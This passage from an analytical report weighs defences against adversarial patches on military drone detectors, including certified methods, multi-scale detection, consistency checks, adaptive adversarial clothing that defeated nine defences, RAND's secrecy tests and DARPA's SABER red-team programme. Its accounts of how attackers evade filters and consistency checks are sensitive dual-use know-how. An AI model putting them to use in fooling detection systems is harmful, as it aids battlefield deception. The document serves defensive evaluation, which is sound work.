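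Certified methods for detectors need a lot of computing. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, which divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. If it blanks each side of every line in turn, the detector has to run 120 times per frame, which takes 2.4 seconds at 20 milliseconds a run. With one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32 to 69, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, raised it to 87. Zheng and colleagues add that the computing ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

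Randomised smoothing, which combines a model's outputs on many noisy copies of a picture, can require thousands of runs of the model per frame. Its guarantee covers faint changes across the whole picture, not patches. *ARMOR* tested it on aerial pictures, where even patches of random colours cut the average confidence to 0.46.

### Several image scales

In their 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture, running a detector on every version and combining the results, because they consider a patch extremely unlikely to work at every scale. One of RAND's own patches failed after a slight change in size, but an attacker who varies the size while computing a patch can make it work over a wider range of sizes.

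A shrunken copy of a picture takes less computing to process than the original because the number of pixels falls with the square of the width. If computing is proportional to the number of pixels, processing copies at 100, 75 and 50 percent of full width takes 1 + 0.56 + 0.25 = 1.81 times the computing of the full-size copy alone. A copy at double width takes four times as much by itself. Small vehicles may disappear from the shrunken copies, so shrinking helps mainly when the target is large in the picture.

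Accepting a detection at any scale makes hiding harder but also adds false alarms. The network of ten cameras from the first section had about 86 false alarms a day, and with three scales it could have as many as 260 if each scale produced different ones. A defender can instead have a person check when the scales disagree. If using several scales is too expensive, RAND suggests investing in one model that works when the target is very small in the picture, because the attacker then needs an enormous pattern. These proposals are reasonable, but RAND did not measure their effect, and there appears to be no recent aerial test against an attacker who prepared for them.

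### Consistency over time

A consistency check compares the model's output across frames. It can flag a truck that vanishes on an open road, or a bounding box that suddenly halves in width. Simple checks compare only a few numbers per frame, so a small drone can run them easily. Other checks use additional models to judge whether a person's posture and movement look natural, which takes more computing.

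Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella patterns with such checks in mind. Their program controls the shape and position of the false box and keeps it consistent from frame to frame, which they report can bypass several kinds of check. A tracker's output is also naturally smooth, so there are fewer sudden jumps to detect.

A check could also use the drone's own movement. If a drone flies from 12 metres away from a person to 9, and the person stands still, the box around them should become a third wider. If its width stays the same, either the box is wrong or the person has backed away 3 metres. At the 5 metres a second recorded in one of Xie and colleagues' flights, the person would have had to run backwards, so a limit on plausible speed might have exposed the attack. The check would miss an attack that drew the drone in more slowly, or one on a drone tracking a vehicle, which can easily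 drive at that speed.

The check also has to tolerate real but unexpected events, such as a truck disappearing behind trees or a person starting to run. If a drone abandons its target after every odd frame, an opponent can defeat it by causing odd frames.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the computation and search for a pattern that still lowers the detector's score after the filter has cleaned the picture or the defender has retrained the weights. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

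Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed computed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. One of the detectors they tested had been defended by adversarial training. Clothes computed against an undefended detector hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in only 5 percent of frames, but clothes computed against that detector itself hid the wearer in 77 percent. Testing with only the first set would therefore have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

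The team then computed one pattern against three detectors at once: an undefended one, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The team had targeted only two of the nine defences in the study, but clothes with this pattern succeeded against all nine, in 65 to 98 percent of frames. An attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a drone uses.

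The test favours the attacker in some ways. Clothes cover much more of a target than a roof patch does, the camera was close, and the adversarial training had used faint changes to the whole picture instead of patches. But the pattern also mattered. In the digital tests, clothes with a random pattern had little effect on most of the defended detectors. The exception was a filter called SAC, which reduced the average precision on randomly patterned clothes to 48, from 89 without a filter. It may have removed harmless patterns along with the people wearing them.

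Zheng and colleagues also found SAC easy to bypass, while PAD resisted their adaptive attacks well. They attribute PAD's resistance to its use of a large, complex model, which makes the attacker's calculation difficult. This difficulty does not guarantee protection, because someone may find a better way to do the calculation.

A low-budget adversary usually knows little about the enemy's defences, so the *ARMOR* average of 0.75 with a printed patch is a better guide than 0.48 to what such an attacker faces. But many defences are public, and an attacker who captures a drone may find its defence on board.

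### RAND's tests of secrecy

If knowing the model helps an attacker, a defender can try to keep it secret or change it. In 2022, RAND tested two ways of doing this on the small image-sorting network described earlier, whose ordinary accuracy was 73 percent.

The first defence was to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and use only one model at a time. If an opponent steals the weights of the model in use, the defender switches to another, and the opponent's white-box attack becomes a black-box attack.

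| Situation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data, weights stolen | 8% |
| One model trained on all the data, attacker knows neither its data nor its design | 18% |
| Three models trained on a third of the data each, attacker knows neither | 10–12% |

Splitting the training data lowers accuracy by six to eight percentage points if no theft occurs, while replacing the model after a theft raises it by only two to four. RAND concludes that splitting the data usually does more harm than good and may make sense only when theft is very likely. Armies already lack training data, so they would probably lose even more accuracy by splitting it.

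RAND also scrambled the pixels of every picture in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But it reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent even without an attack, because networks of this type recognise patterns among neighbouring pixels and scrambling destroys many of them. An opponent who captures a drone might also recover the scrambling method from it.

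The exact losses may differ for a military detector, but the tests are good reason to doubt secrecy measures that weaken the model. Keeping training data and design details confidential does not weaken it, and Zhang and colleagues recommend doing so.

### SABER and GARD

In March 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to test attacks on military systems in realistic conditions. The programme page, *SABER*, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model.

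SABER followed an earlier DARPA programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which mainly produced tools for researchers. These include Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences, and additions to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library. GARD also produced APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of scenes with printed patches of 60 kinds. Such tools make defences easier to compare, but a fixed set of photographs cannot show how an opponent would adapt to a new defence.

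*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) aims to build a red team that combines attacks on models with physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare. It sets out exercises with two kinds of vehicle.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
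| Sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar, radar, vegetation imaging | Ordinary camera, optional thermal camera |
| Measure of success | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team's 24-month plan is to spend four months preparing, nine on ground vehicles and nine on drones, and then write up what it has learned. Bastian, who manages the programme, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and links around it.

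SABER measures the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

where *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres a second to 8, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and the weights are equal. Then *R* is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. If the team halves the cost of the attack, *R* rises to 1.94 although the vehicle is no slower. The formula therefore rewards cheap attacks, which makes SABER unusually relevant to low-budget adversaries.

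The design addresses several weaknesses of the trials described earlier. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the team will attack with different levels of knowledge of the target, must handle several sensors at once, and will also test poisoned data. The results will account for the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle. DARPA planned to form the team from several contractors and government staff, with a single contractor building the shared toolkit.

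SABER looks for weaknesses and does not develop defences, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. Outsiders may learn little, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of working attacks would help opponents, but it also keeps smaller armies from learning which defences fail.

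### Human review

People can recognise many tricks that fool a model. Someone looking at a clear picture can see that a truck with a bright sheet on its roof is still a truck. A reviewer can also reject a false detection on a patch, or a sign that does not fit the rest of the scene. A good dummy is harder to recognise, and a truck only 34 pixels wide may be too small to judge.

People who review only the model's detections, as in RAND's scenario, cannot find the trucks it missed. Pictures where the results differ between two scales or sensors are therefore worth adding to the random checks described earlier.

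False alarms make reviewers' work harder even when the reviewers have time to check every picture. Suppose a detector reports 10 real trucks and 40 false ones a day, so one detection in five is real. If an opponent then sets out 50 dummies that each cause three false detections a day, only one detection in 20 is real. A reviewer who has just rejected 19 in a row will probably look less carefully at the next.

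Human review is most practical when one pilot watches one drone's video. The pilot needs to check the target before terminal guidance, because review ends if the link drops during that stage.

### What a small force could afford

The table is for a force with a few drone crews, one workstation with a gaming graphics card and no test range. It also includes sensor fusion, data screening, signatures and inventories from earlier sections. The last column is a judgement based on the costs above.

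| Defence | Attacks covered | Main cost | Affordable for a small force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with random patches and blacked-out backgrounds | Patches on vehicles | Hundreds of labelled pictures; lower confidence in unfamiliar conditions | Yes |
| Repeated training on computed patches | Patches similar to those in training | Retraining after every new patch | Yes, for a few rounds |
| Light patch filter | Some patches, if the attacker does not know the filter | About 4% more processing | Yes |
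| Heavy patch filter such as PAD | More kinds of patch, but unreliable from the air | About 30 seconds per picture | Not on a drone |
| Certified defence | Any pattern within a set size and number | Dozens to thousands of runs per frame | No |
| Several image scales | Patterns that work at only one scale | About 1.8 times the computing for three scales; more false alarms | At a ground station |
| Simple consistency checks | Sudden jumps and disappearances | Very little computing; some real targets lost | Yes |
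| Swapping models trained on split data | Use of stolen weights | Weaker models | Yes, but rarely worthwhile |
| Scrambling the input | Most computed patterns, while the method stays secret | 20% of ordinary accuracy | Yes, but rarely worthwhile |
| Sensor fusion | Attacks on one type of sensor | Extra weight, power and equipment | At a ground station |
| Data screening | Many poisoned pictures | Hours of checking by hand | Yes, for small collections |
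| Signatures and inventories | Files changed after signing; parts with known faults | Record-keeping and honest suppliers | Yes |
| Human review | False detections and visible tricks | Constant attention | Yes, with few drones per person |
| Red team | Weaknesses anywhere in the system | Specialists, vehicles and test flights | Only simple trials, such as flying its own drones over its own disguised trucks |
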